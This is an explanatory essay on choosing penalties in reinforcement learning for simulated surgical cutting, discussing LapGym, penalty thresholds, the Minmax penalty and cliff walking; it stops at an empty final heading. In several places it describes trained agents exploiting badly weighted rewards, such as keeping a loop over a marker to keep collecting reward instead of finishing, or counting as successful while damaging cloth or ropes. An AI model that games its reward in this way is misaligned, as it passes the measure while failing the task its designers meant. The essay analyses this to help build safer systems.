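# Punishing unsafe behaviour in reinforcement learning when safe and unsafe states look alike

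## Background on rewards, penalties and exploration

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that earned higher scores. To discourage damage, designers usually subtract from the score whenever damage occurs. How well this works depends on how much they subtract and what the program can observe.

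*LapGym* (Scheikl, Gyenes and colleagues, 2023) simulates twelve exercises for robot-assisted surgery. In one of them, a robot arm holding surgical scissors has to cut along a line drawn on a cloth and leave the rest of the cloth whole. Surgical students practise a version of this task. Closing the blades is the right movement when they are on the line, but it ruins the cloth when they are a millimetre to the side, and the camera picture looks much the same in both cases.

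### The basic terms

The agent is the program that controls the scissors, and the environment is everything the agent acts on: the scissors, the cloth and the physics of cutting. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, such as tilting the scissors slightly or closing the jaws. The policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on the observation. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and training changes the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine which action it outputs.

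The state is a full description of the world, including the exact distance between blade and line. The observation is what the agent receives about the state, perhaps a small camera image. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an online introduction to the field's terms, warns that the usual notation blurs the two by writing the symbol for the state where the agent has only an observation. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, uses the letter s for either. This is harmless in a game where the board shows everything, but it matters a good deal when cutting the cloth, because a policy that works from the current observation has to treat two states alike if they produce the same observation. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a picture of a door, which could come from many places in a building, each of which may require a different action. This is called perceptual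 aliasing. The troublesome case for safety is when a safe state and an unsafe state produce identical or nearly identical observations.

After each action the agent also receives a reward, a single number produced by a rule the designers write. Scheikl and colleagues use a weighted sum, in which desirable features of the situation raise the total and undesirable ones lower it. A cut off the line is a violation, an event the designers never want to happen, and the negative reward for it is a penalty of size P. The agent receives only the total. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a correct snip earns +1 and that P is 5. A movement that cuts a little of the line and a little of the good cloth then earns −4, and that number doesn't show which part of the movement was at fault.

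One attempt at the task, from a fresh cloth to a finished cut or the end of the allotted time, is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the second and so on, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number below 1. Scheikl and colleagues set it to 0.995. With the rewards above, a correct snip followed by a wrong one and another correct one would give a return of 1 − 0.995 × 5 + 0.995² × 1, or about −2.98. Discounting has little effect over three steps but matters over a whole cut. Each step in their simulation lasts a tenth of a second, so a reward ten seconds away is 100 steps away and is multiplied by 0.995¹⁰⁰, which leaves about 61% of its full value. With a discount factor of 0.95, less than 1% would remain, so the reward for finishing the line would barely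 affect the return, while the penalty for an immediate slip would still count in full. Murphy's rule of thumb is that the agent looks ahead roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 20 seconds of cutting at 0.995 and two seconds at 0.95.

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect if it follows its policy from there. Suppose that at some point on the line the policy cuts correctly nine times in ten and slips once in ten. The average reward for the next snip is then 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, and the value of the state is 0.4 plus the expected discounted value of the next state. An action also has a value. The value of closing the blades now is the return the agent can expect if it closes them and then follows its policy.

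The aim of training is the policy with the highest expected return. Nothing in that aim forbids a violation. A penalty lowers the return of policies that commit one, and a careless policy can still come out ahead if carelessness earns enough elsewhere. (Researchers who want a limit on violations, whatever the reward, use a different formulation, the constrained Markov decision process, which keeps a separate account of safety costs.)

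### How an agent learns from a reward

Value-based methods estimate what each action is worth and then pick the action with the highest estimate. The best known of them is Q-learning. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for action a in state s, and corrects it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

In this formula, r is the reward just received, s′ is the state the agent has landed in, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. Suppose the estimate for closing the blades is 2. The agent closes them, slips, and receives −5, and the best action in the new position has an estimate of 1. With γ = 0.995 and η = 0.1, the bracketed term is −5 + 0.995 − 2 = −6.005, and the estimate falls from 2 to about 1.4. The estimate is still positive after one slip, but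 several in a row would make it negative. In a small problem, the estimates can be stored in a table with one entry for each state and action. Camera images would require far too many entries, so a neural network supplies the estimates instead. A correction after one image then also shifts the estimates for similar images, which is called generalisation.

An agent that always took the action with the highest estimated value would never discover that it had underrated another one. An agent therefore has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it does not yet know. The simplest method is to take a random action with a small probability ε and the action with the highest estimate otherwise. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the agent tries the lower-rated action 5% of the time. Murphy compares this with Boltzmann exploration, where the probabilities depend on the estimates themselves.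 If the estimates are 4.9 and 5.1, an agent using the Boltzmann rule (at the setting in that comparison) tries the lower-rated action 45% of the time; if they are 1 and 9, it practically never does. Under the random-action rule, the share is 5% in both cases. During training, a heavily penalised action therefore keeps a small share of the tries under the random-action rule but can lose nearly all of them under the Boltzmann rule.

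Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. They estimate how a small change in each of the network's parameters would change the expected return, then move the parameters in the direction that raises it. Scheikl and colleagues train all their agents with one such method, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO runs the current policy for a batch of steps and estimates the advantage of each action taken, which is the value of the action minus the value of the state. The advantage measures how much better the action was than the policy's average behaviour in that state. PPO then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. A penalty for a slip lowers the return below what the policy usually gets from that position, so the movement that caused the slip becomes less likely.

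PPO also discourages large policy changes within a single round. In the version that OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization* describes, an update gains nothing further once it has changed an action's probability by more than a set fraction, commonly between 10% and 30%. With a limit of 20%, an update gains nothing from raising a probability of 0.10 above 0.12 after the action went well, or from lowering it below 0.08 after the action went badly. Each round starts from the new policy, so an action that keeps drawing penalties can still become very unlikely over many rounds.

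PPO explores through random noise in its policy. For a movement such as turning the scissors, the network gives an average angle, and the agent draws the actual angle from a bell curve around it. If the average is 10 degrees and the spread (the standard deviation) is 2 degrees, about two tries in three fall between 8 and 12 degrees. In the set-up of Scheikl and colleagues, the agent learns the spread during training, but the spread does not depend on the observation, so the noise is as large when the blade is at the edge of the line as when it is well clear of the cloth. OpenAI notes that the policy typically becomes less random during training, because the updates favour rewards it has already found. It also notes that the policy can get stuck in a local optimum, a behaviour that earns more than similar ones but less than some quite different behaviour.

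Neither kind of exploration avoids danger. A random action or a noisy wrist rotation will sometimes move the blade off the line, so an agent that learns to cut this way will spoil some cloth.

### Safety during training and safety afterwards

Whether damage done during training matters depends on what "safe" means. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) separates two goals. Safe deployment requires the agent to act safely once training is over, but allows violations during training. Safe exploration also requires guarantees during training, so that the agent never does anything catastrophic while it learns. According to *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the field has traditionally focused on the final policy and overlooked how the agent behaves during training. That is good enough where an accurate simulator exists,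 but not where, as Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) put it in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, collecting data means deploying a partially trained policy.

Ruining a thousand cloths in a simulator wastes some computing time, but even the first wrong cut on a patient does harm. Scheikl and colleagues point out that unwanted cuts in surgery are generally irreversible.

A penalty does little for safe exploration because the agent must commit a violation to receive it. The penalty may well make violations rarer later in training, but it cannot prevent the first ones. Designers who penalise violations in simulation are therefore trying to make the finished policy safe.

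The two goals are sometimes harder to separate. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early agenda for research on accidents in machine learning, recommended doing as much exploration as possible in simulation, where there is less opportunity for catastrophe. It also said that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, because no simulator captures a complex situation perfectly. It suggested learning about the dangers in simulation and then exploring more cautiously outside it. For the scissors, the policy would learn to avoid bad cuts before it was used on real tissue, where it would still have a little to learn.

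### The difficulty with penalties

Scheikl and colleagues train in simulation. They write that undesired behaviour does no real damage while the agent is learning, but is unacceptable when the robot carries out the task. Negative rewards are the typical solution, but designers have to take care that these do not hinder exploration. Giving the cutting exercise as their example, they write that "this balance is especially precarious if desired and undesired states appear very similar". They mean that the observations are similar, although the states themselves may be as different as a good cut and a ruined cloth.

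If P is too small, a sloppy agent gets a higher return than a careful one, because it finishes the line sooner and takes only a few penalties. If P is too large, the problem arises early in training, when the agent's movements are close to random and most of its cuts near the line are bad. It collects many heavy penalties for closing the blades near the cloth before it has made enough good cuts to learn what reward they bring, and the quickest way to improve its return is to stop closing the blades.

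Look-alike states make this worse because the image that came before a penalty is nearly the same as one from which a correct cut would have earned a reward. A network that learns to avoid cutting when it sees the first image will, to some extent, also avoid cutting when it sees the second. If a designer keeps raising P until the slips stop, the agent may also stop cutting along the line.

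## Precision cutting, where the problem was stated

Scheikl and colleagues discuss the problem of look-alike states in a single paragraph near the end of their paper. Their appendices list the reward weights for the cutting exercise, which show that the agents they trained received a very small penalty for a bad cut.

### The exercise

The scissors are the long, thin kind that surgeons use in keyhole operations. The shaft enters the body through a small opening in the abdominal wall. The simulation treats this opening as a fixed point where the shaft can't shift sideways, so the scissors can only tilt, pan, spin about their own axis and slide in or out. The agent controls these four movements and the angle of the jaws. Even a straight cut usually requires several of these controls at once.

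The simulation holds the cloth along its far edge and at the two near corners. This keeps the cloth taut enough to cut, but it still deforms when the scissors press on it, and the path to be cut deforms with it. The path is either a straight line or a sine wave. In the fixed version, it is the same in every episode, and the straight line runs along the middle of the cloth for half its depth. In the random version, the line's slope, sideways position and length change between episodes, as do the sine wave's height and wavelength. Scheikl and colleagues randomised the path so that the agent would have to look at it. On a fixed path, an agent can memorise one sequence of movements and repeat it.

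An attempt succeeds once the agent has cut 85% of the path. Otherwise it runs for 500 steps, or 50 seconds of simulated time. Damage to the rest of the cloth doesn't end the attempt (in early experiments, ending attempts at a violation had made learning more likely to fail).

Some agents received a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and others a list of 75 numbers. Twelve of the numbers describe the scissors' position and orientation, the four movements and the jaw angle. The other 63 are the coordinates of 21 points, with ten on the path, ten elsewhere on the cloth and one where the path comes closest to the scissors. Both kinds of agent saw the four most recent observations together, which gave them some information about motion.

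### What the default rewards imply

These are the main terms in the reward:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The agent completes the task | +50, once |
| The agent cuts more of the path | +10 × the increase in the share cut |
| The agent cuts outside the path | −0.1 per unit |
| The scissors move towards or away from the path | −500 × the change in distance |
| The scissors are away from the path | −1 × the distance, at every step |

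Without the distance terms and discounting, an agent earns 8.5 for cutting 85% of the path and another 50 for completing the task, so an attempt with no damage earns 58.5. Each unit of damage from cutting in the wrong place subtracts 0.1, which the agent can earn back by cutting another 1% of the path. The completion reward alone offsets the penalty for 500 units of damage. An agent that finishes with 100 units of damage still earns 48.5, more than four fifths of the reward for a clean cut.

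Discounting also rewards haste, and Scheikl and colleagues rely on it to make agents finish sooner, but at these weights it discourages care. With a discount factor of 0.995, each step of delay shrinks the completion reward by half a percent. An agent 100 steps from the end values that reward at about 30, so one more step of delay lowers its value by about 0.15, which is more than the penalty for a unit of damage. If the agent can save a step by cutting one unit of good cloth, its return goes up.

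The weight of −500 applies to changes in distance from the path. Moving towards the path earns exactly what the reverse movement loses, so (again ignoring discounting) an agent gains nothing by going back and forth. The size of this reward depends on the unit of length, which the paper doesn't give for this exercise. If it is the metre, as in the suite's simple reaching exercise, moving a millimetre closer earns 0.5, enough to offset the penalty for five units of damage. Whatever the unit, the agent gets plenty of guidance towards the line before it makes its first cut. Once there, it can hold the jaws open and lose almost nothing, because the default reward doesn't penalise time.

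It also matters what counts as a "unit" of cutting outside the path, which the table of weights doesn't define. It could be a time step in which the scissors cut good cloth, or a piece of cloth that they remove. The simulator represents the cloth as a mesh of small elements and cuts by deleting them. *Carving algorithm*, a thread on the simulator's user forum, describes how the software looks for collisions between the tool and the mesh and changes the mesh when it finds one. The reward in the suite's rope-cutting exercise counts these changes, so the cloth exercise probably counts removed pieces too.

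If the penalty were applied per time step, the 500-step limit would cap the total at 50, the same as the reward for completing the task. If it is applied per removed piece, there is no such cap, and one bad closure of the jaws can incur several penalties. The total then also depends on how finely the designer divides the cloth, which is one of the exercise's adjustable settings. Halving the width of the pieces puts about four times as many in the same area, so the penalty for the same wound is about four times as large, even with the weight still at −0.1. Anyone comparing penalties across two versions of the exercise would have to correct for this.

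Low penalties are common in the suite. In exercises where the default rewards penalise collisions, the penalty is 0.1 or less, while the reward for completing the exercise is between 50 and 200. The default rewards also track whether the scissors would leave their workspace or break the constraint of the fixed entry point, but give both a weight of zero. Scheikl and colleagues present the weights as reasonable defaults that users can change. For cutting, their choice favours exploration, because an untrained agent can make many bad cuts for little total penalty.

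### What the agents achieved

Scheikl and colleagues repeated each training run with eight random seeds. Each run ended after ten million steps or 48 hours, whichever came first. Ten million steps amount to more than eleven days of simulated cutting and at least 20,000 attempts. Agents that received numbers and agents that received images both finished with a success rate of about 95% on a fixed path. On random paths, the rate fell to 60% with numbers and 50% with images.

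These rates may understate what the method could do with more time. After a cut, the simulator has to restart with a new cloth, which is slow, and better agents need more new cloths because they finish more often. This reduced the number of steps per second by a factor of three to ten across the cutting and dissection exercises, so the better agents tended to reach the 48-hour limit after fewer training steps.

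The 95% is weak evidence about look-alike states, because an agent that has memorised the movements doesn't need to see where the line is. The random paths are more informative. The list of 75 numbers includes the position of the scissors and the nearest point of the path, so it distinguishes a blade on the line from a blade beside it much more clearly than a small image does. If similar images had been the main obstacle, the agents given numbers should have done much better, but they were only ten percentage points ahead. Scheikl and colleagues offer the partial explanation that a limited number of points describes a deformed cloth poorly. The low penalty may also have contributed, because an agent that loses almost no reward for bad cuts won't learn to avoid cutting, even if it confuses them with good ones.

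The gap might also be larger than the success rates show. An attempt counts as a success when the agent has cut 85% of the path, even if it has also shredded the cloth on both sides. Scheikl and colleagues don't report the damage outside the path, which is what a surgeon would care about most, so two agents with the same success rate could cause vastly different amounts of it.

They also kept the rewards constant. They varied the shape of the path, whether it changed between attempts, and the kind of observation, to see what made the exercises harder for a standard algorithm. They never varied the penalty for bad cuts, so no experiment supports their remark that the balance is especially precarious in this exercise. Their judgement still deserves some credit, because they had built twelve such exercises and chosen the weights by hand. They describe a comparable failure in another exercise,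 where the agent has to slip a loop over a marked cylinder and pull it tight. When the reward for having the loop over the marking was too high, the agent kept it there to go on collecting the reward and never pulled it tight, because finishing would have ended the episode. So they had seen a badly chosen weight spoil a task, though that weight was on a reward rather than a penalty.

To test their remark, one could train agents with penalties of several sizes, count both the completed cuts and the damage, and repeat this with lines that are easier or harder to see. The exercise already has the necessary settings, including line thickness and an optional marker at the point of the path nearest to the scissors. Five penalties and two line widths, with eight seeds each, would make 80 runs. At 48 hours per run, that is at most 160 days of computing, which can be split across the available machines.

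### Rope cutting and tissue dissection

Two other exercises in the suite involve cutting, and they balance rewards and penalties differently. In rope cutting, several ropes hang between two walls, and the agent must cut the green one with an electrocautery hook, an instrument that cuts with heat. If the task calls for three cuts, another rope turns green after each correct one. A correct cut adds 5 to the reward and a wrong one subtracts 5. Completing the task adds another 10, and failing it by leaving too few ropes to finish subtracts 20.

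Suppose the agent's task is to cut one of five ropes, and each severed rope counts once. An untrained agent that cuts at random has one chance in five of gaining 15 for the green rope and four chances in five of losing 5 for a wrong one, for an average of −1. With ten ropes the average is −3. Leaving the ropes alone earns 0, so not cutting is the better policy until the agent can identify the green rope and aim at it.

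The results fit this arithmetic. Agents that received images succeeded about 40% of the time when they had to cut one rope out of five, and never when they had to cut three out of ten. The total number of ropes affected success more than the number to be cut. But more ropes also make it harder to reach the right one without touching another. Agents that received images also failed at the suite's reaching exercise, whose default reward has no penalty for violations, unless the target was large. Poor aim alone could therefore explain the rope results. Agents that received numbers instead of images did much better at rope cutting under the same penalties, as one would expect if the size of the penalty matters less once an agent knows where the ropes are.

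Rope cutting also shows that an agent can succeed while behaving unsafely. When only one rope has to be cut, the agent can cut all four wrong ropes before the green one, and the attempt would still count towards the success rate. Its reward would be −5, which is worse than doing nothing.

In the tissue dissection task, blue connective tissue joins a flap of red tissue to a rigid board. The agent has to free the flap by cutting the blue tissue, without damaging the flap. It earns 0.5 for each unit of connective tissue it cuts and loses 0.1 for each unit of flap, so cutting one unit of connective tissue offsets the penalty for cutting five units of flap. Agents given images reached about 60% on average, though the runs varied widely, while agents given numbers stayed below 10%.

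| Exercise | Cost of one unit of wrong cutting | Reward for completing the task | Success with images | Success with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloth, fixed path | 0.1 | 50 | about 95% | about 95% |
| Cloth, random path | 0.1 | 50 | 50% | 60% |
| Ropes | 5 | 10 | 0% to about 40% | much higher than with images |
| Tissue | 0.1 | 50 | about 60% | below 10% |

The tissue result is the suite's best evidence that an agent needs an observation in which right and wrong cuts differ. In the image, the tissue to cut is blue and the tissue to spare is red. The list of numbers describes each tissue with ten points, which may not be enough to locate the boundary between them once both have deformed. Scheikl and colleagues write that the agents with numbers faced an uncertainty that the agents with images did not. The penalty was the same for both, so it can't account for the difference. We don't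 know how either group would have done with a heavier penalty.

### Cutting in other simulators and on real robots

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) measured damage directly. In *Manipulating Soft Tissues by Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, they simulated scissors that cut a given outline while a gripper pulled on the sheet to keep it in position. They measured error as the symmetric difference, the area in either the intended shape or the shape actually cut, but not in both. This area grows whether the scissors stray inwards or outwards. Their best method divided each outline into segments, pulled on a different point for each and pinned the sheet where segments met. Over 14 outlines, it was on average 55% more accurate than cutting without any pulling. The pins accounted for much of the improvement, reducing the error on 13 of the 14 outlines, in one case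 from 135 to about 37.

The agent in that study controlled only the gripper. The scissors cut regardless, so even a heavy penalty could not have taught the agent to avoid errors by not cutting. LapGym's agent also controls the jaws, so it can avoid errors that way. Bourdillon, Garg and colleagues (2022) had also trained simulated scissors with PPO, rewarding them for following a desired path along soft tissue and comparing constant rewards with proportional ones.

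In *Sim2Real Rope Cutting with a Surgical Robot Using Vision-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Haiderbhai, Gondokaryono and colleagues trained a rope-cutting agent entirely in simulation, from images, then tested it on a real robot, the research version of the da Vinci surgical system. They varied the simulation at random during training (domain randomisation) so that the agent wouldn't come to depend on the simulation's exact details. The real robot cut the rope in 97.5% of two-dimensional trials and 90% of three-dimensional trials, with ropes of different thickness and tension. It still cut the rope when the researchers moved the camera or the lights during an attempt.

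These results are far better than LapGym's 40%, but the task is more forgiving because the agent only has to cut the rope, not pick one out of several. Haiderbhai and colleagues found they needed a specialised reward for placing the jaws precisely around the rope. Their success suggests that reinforcement learning from small images is good enough for accurate cutting when the reward guides the agent to the right position, but it is weaker evidence about tasks where a near miss is a violation.

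The closest real-world counterpart to cutting along a line on cloth is *ScissorBot* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), in which a robot arm with scissors cut along curves drawn on a sheet of paper hung from its top edge. On real paper, *ScissorBot* reports a Chamfer distance of 2 millimetres, roughly the average distance between the cut and the drawn curve. That was comparable to people cutting with one hand. The robot learned by imitating examples in simulation. An agent that copies good cuts doesn't have to make bad ones and be penalised for them, so there is no penalty size to choose. This favours demonstrations, although an error of 2 millimetres would still be serious in many operations.

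Sometimes the surface doesn't show where a cut becomes unsafe. *RoboNinja* (2023) describes a robot that cuts soft material away from a hard core, like the flesh off a mango. The core usually can't be seen from outside, so the robot infers its position from collisions while cutting and adjusts its next movement. *Towards Automated Chicken Deboning via Learning-based Dynamically-Adaptive 6-DoF Multi-Material Cutting* (2025) addresses a similar problem in a shoulder joint, where the knife has to pass through a narrow gap between bones. The learned policy did up to four times as well as cutting along a preset course, judged by success and by avoiding bone, and the experiments showed that it needed to sense force. Both robots had information beyond the image, but to get it they had to touch or come close to what they were meant to avoid, which is acceptable with a chicken bone but much less so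 with an artery.

Newer work still uses penalties. In *A Perception-Manipulation Robotics System for Food Cutting* (2026), a robot learns how hard to press and how fast to saw. One part of its reward penalises the energy the knife uses, and the other rewards the knife's downward progress. Pressing harder speeds up the cut but also meets more resistance. A little extra effort harms no one, but weighting the two parts poses the same kind of problem as in LapGym. If the energy penalty is too large relative to the progress reward, the robot scores highest by barely moving the knife.

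## How large a penalty must be to deter

A penalty deters an agent when it makes the violation's expected return lower than that of the best safe alternative. The penalty therefore has to outweigh what the agent gains by taking the risk, which may be more than it appears.

### The threshold

Suppose an agent can choose between a careful route and a risky one. Before any penalty, the careful route has an expected return of Gₛ and the risky route has an expected return of Gᵣ. The chance of a violation is pₛ on the careful route and pᵣ on the risky one. If each violation costs P, the careful route is better when Gₛ − pₛP is greater than Gᵣ − pᵣP. Provided that the risky route really is riskier, this means

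P > (Gᵣ − Gₛ) / (pᵣ − pₛ)

In the cloth-cutting exercise, the completion reward of 50 is worth 30.3 to an agent 100 steps from the end. A hurried cut that saves ten steps raises this to 31.8, a gain of about 1.56. If the hurried cut damages the cloth half the time and the careful cut never does, the penalty P must exceed 3.1 to deter the hurried cut. If the careful cut also damages the cloth 40% of the time, the difference in risk is only 0.1 and P must exceed 15.6. If both cuts are equally likely to damage the cloth, no penalty will deter the hurried cut.

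The threshold also changes during an episode. Near the end, finishing now instead of in ten steps is worth about 2.4, because discounting has not yet shrunk the completion reward. With a 50% risk of damage, P then has to exceed 4.9. A penalty of 4 would deter the agent in the middle of the line but not at the end. A designer who uses one fixed penalty has to set it high enough for the situation where the agent is most tempted to take the risk.

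### When the violation comes later

An action can make a violation inevitable long before it happens. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give the example of a car that hasn't yet hit a pedestrian but is too close to stop in time. They call such a state irrecoverable and assume that a violation follows within H steps of entering one. For the car, H is the time it takes to brake to a halt.

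The analysis assumes that an agent that reaches a violation stays there forever and receives a reward of −C at every step. All other rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and actions have predictable results. The aim is to find a C large enough that the agent never prefers an unsafe action.

The best case for an unsafe action is that the agent collects r_max for H steps and −C ever after. Its return is then

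[ r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ ] / (1 − γ)

The worst case for a safe action is that the agent stays safe but receives r_min forever, for a return of r_min / (1 − γ). If the first quantity is below the second, every safe action beats every unsafe one. Solving for C gives

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

The delay enters through γᴴ. A violation 100 steps away barely registers with an agent that discounts at 0.99, since only 37% of the penalty's value is left, so C has to be larger to compensate. The same payments are also worth C/(1 − γ) as a single penalty at the moment of the violation, which is easier to compare with the penalties designers normally use:

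| Rewards per step | H | C must exceed | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 10 | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 0 to 1 | 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| −1 to 0 | 10 | 1.11 | 111 |
| −1 to 0 | 100 | 2.73 | 273 |

The last two rows describe the same tasks as the first two, with 1 subtracted from every ordinary reward. This doesn't change which safe route is best, but it raises the single penalty needed by 100. An agent that can earn rewards by staying safe would forfeit them by committing a violation, which helps deter it. If staying safe may instead mean losing 1 at every step forever, a violation has to be worse than the total of those losses.

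The bound is cautious because it compares the worst safe future with the best unsafe one. Suppose an agent can safely earn 0.5 per step, rewards range from 0 to 1, and H is 10. No penalty is then needed, because ten steps at a reward of 1 followed by zero reward are worth less than a steady 0.5. A designer who doesn't know how much a safe agent can earn has to assume the worst case and will often set the penalty higher than necessary.

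The bound is more complicated when violations depend on chance. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension in which safe actions lead to a violation with a probability below p, while unsafe actions lead to one within H steps with a probability of at least q. One of their conditions divides by qγᴴ − p, so qγᴴ must be larger than p. They also note that their definitions force q to be no larger than p, in which case no penalty satisfies the condition. Assuming that unsafe actions are sufficiently more likely than safe ones to lead to a violation would fix this. For example, suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, γ = 0.99, H = 10, and unsafe actions lead to a violation at least half the time. The penalty C then has to exceed about 1.6 if safe actions lead to one at most 10% of the time, and about 10.5 if they do so up to 40% of the time, compared with 0.11 when chance plays no part.

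Thomas and colleagues built the bound into an algorithm that learns to predict the results of its actions. It predicts short continuations, ten steps long in the main experiments, and learns from predicted violations as well as real ones. After every episode, it recalculates C from the lowest and highest rewards so far, so nobody has to choose C by hand. They tested the algorithm on four simulated walking or running robots. Three had to move forward without falling over, and the fourth had to do so without hitting its head on the ground.

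The algorithm performed as well as or better than several safe-learning methods that don't predict, with a fraction of the violations, but much of that advantage could come from prediction. A better test of the penalty is the comparison with the same algorithm at C = 0, which learned about as fast but committed more violations. When C was fixed at several values, larger ones led to substantially fewer violations but slower progress on the task.

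### The Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, looked for the smallest penalty that makes an agent as safe as its environment allows, whatever the task rewards are. They consider episodes without discounting that end in either a safe or an unsafe terminal state. Their formula, which they call the Minmax penalty, gives the reward an agent should receive on entering an unsafe one:

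R̄ = min{ R_min, (R_min − R_max) D/C }

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest task rewards. D is the diameter of the environment, the largest expected number of steps to a terminal state over all starting states and all policies that are sure to reach one. When the diameter is large, a safe agent may receive negative rewards for many steps, which makes a quick violation more rewarding by comparison.

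C here stands for controllability, not the payment C in the previous bound. It measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. Each pair of policies has a state where their chances of ending safely differ most, and C is the smallest such difference over all pairs. Nangue Tasse and colleagues say C is 1 when actions have predictable results and close to 0 when chance decides nearly everything. Taken literally, the definition also gives 0 whenever two different policies are equally safe, such as two routes around the same obstacle, so it works only if it excludes such pairs.

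The paper's example is a chain of four states. The agent starts in s₀ and should reach the goal, s₃, without entering the unsafe state, s₁. One action leads to s₂, and the next step reaches the goal. The other action leads straight to s₁. Every move has a reward of −1, so reaching the goal returns −2. If entering s₁ also has a reward of −1, the agent does best by going there. Once that reward is below −2, the agent does better by going to the goal. The formula gives the same threshold, R̄ = −2, because R_min is −1, R_max is 0 (the reward for staying in a terminal state), D is 2 and C is 1.

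According to part (i) of the theorem about this formula, any reward below R̄ for entering an unsafe state makes the optimal policy as safe as possible. Part (ii), that any reward above R̄ makes the optimal policy unsafe, is wrong in general. If we swap the two destinations, so that the goal is one step away and the unsafe state is two steps away, D and C don't change and the formula still gives −2. But the agent now goes to the goal even if the reward for entering the unsafe state is no lower than the reward for an ordinary step, because the goal is closer.

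Part (ii) is false even if it means only that some choice of task rewards would make the agent unsafe. Suppose the reward for entering the unsafe state is −1.5. As long as the task rewards stay between −1 and 0, the agent earns at most −1.5 by going there and at least −1 by going to the goal.

The formula can also be far too strict in the original chain. Nangue Tasse and colleagues add chance to it through a number p. With probability p, the first move goes the other way, and each attempt to leave s₂ fails. Working out the returns of both actions gives an exact threshold of −1 − 1/(1 − p) for p below one half:

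| p | Exact threshold | Minmax formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.25 | −2.33 | −4 |
| 0.4 | −2.67 | −10 |

The formula overestimates the penalty needed because it divides by C, which shrinks as p approaches one half. Slips make the careful action less reliable, but they also mean it gives up less reward on average, because the agent ends up on the longer route less often. These two effects cancel in this chain.

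Part (i) is the more useful half, but it requires R_max to be at least 0. If every reward in the chain were −1, the formula would give −1. But an agent that received −1.5 for entering s₁ would still go there, because reaching the goal would give a lower return of −2.

In a later poster, also titled *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) abandoned the exact formula for the Minmax penalty. They instead define it as the smallest penalty that leads to safe optimal policies whatever the task rewards, and D and C provide only a lower and an upper bound on it. They also show that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method can do so efficiently in every case.

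Their practical algorithm never relied on the exact value. It sets the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest values the agent has estimated for any state. If the estimates have ranged from −3 to 8, the penalty is 11. This rule ignores controllability, but Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue that accidents lower the agent's estimates and so slowly raise the penalty anyway. The newest version, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), keeps the rule and notes that it adds no settings for a designer to tune.

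The 2023 tests began with a grid where the agent had to reach a goal without stepping into lava. It earned 1 at the goal and lost 0.1 per step, and a random action replaced its own a quarter of the time. Among fixed penalties between 0 and 5, small ones led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. As the researchers raised the share of random actions to as much as one half, the agent learned larger penalties and took longer, safer routes. It still fell into the lava more often, because it started right next to the lava.

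A harder test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. A small robot had to reach a series of goals without touching hazards, and a collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. Three existing methods, two of them designed to limit safety violations, learned short, risky routes and collided often. The robot with the learned penalty collided far less often but earned lower returns, partly because the reward favoured heading straight for the goal.

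This is good evidence that a penalty scaled to the agent's own value estimates can deter when a reward of −1 does not. The evidence applies less well to cutting cloth, because the robot in Safety Gym received its distance to nearby objects and so could tell a safe position from a dangerous one. The method also assumes that a violation ends the episode and treats all violations as equally bad. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge both limits and describe the resulting policies as very risk-averse.

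### Exploring near an edge

The risk of a violation can come from exploration as well as from the environment or the agent's choice of route. Sutton and Barto's textbook illustrates this with cliff walking, a task on a small grid where the shortest way to the goal runs along the edge of a cliff.

Suppose the path passes ten squares of cliff, each step gives a reward of −1, and the agent takes a random action 10% of the time. With four directions to choose from, it has a 2.5% chance of stepping off at each square, and a 22% chance of doing so somewhere along the edge. Walking one row further from the cliff takes two extra steps and removes nearly all the risk. By the threshold formula, the detour is better once P exceeds about 2/0.22, or 9. For an agent that never explores, the edge is safe, and no penalty would make the detour worthwhile.

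Whether an agent takes the detour depends on how it learns. Q-learning updates its estimates using the best action available in the next state, which ignores any random actions the agent will take later. It therefore learns the path along the edge, and the agent keeps falling off for as long as it explores. A closely related method, SARSA, uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if that action is random. Its estimates include the penalties for falls during exploration, so it learns the safer path.

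Like SARSA, PPO, the method used in the surgical experiments, learns from the returns of its own noisy policy. If noise takes the scissors off the line in one snip out of ten, cutting along the line incurs an average penalty of 0.1P per snip, even for an agent that always aims correctly. In cliff walking, the agent can avoid this penalty by moving up a row, but in the cloth task the line the agent has to cut is itself the edge. It can only make its movements less random or cut less, and cutting less is often easier to learn.

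### Penalties and entropy bonuses

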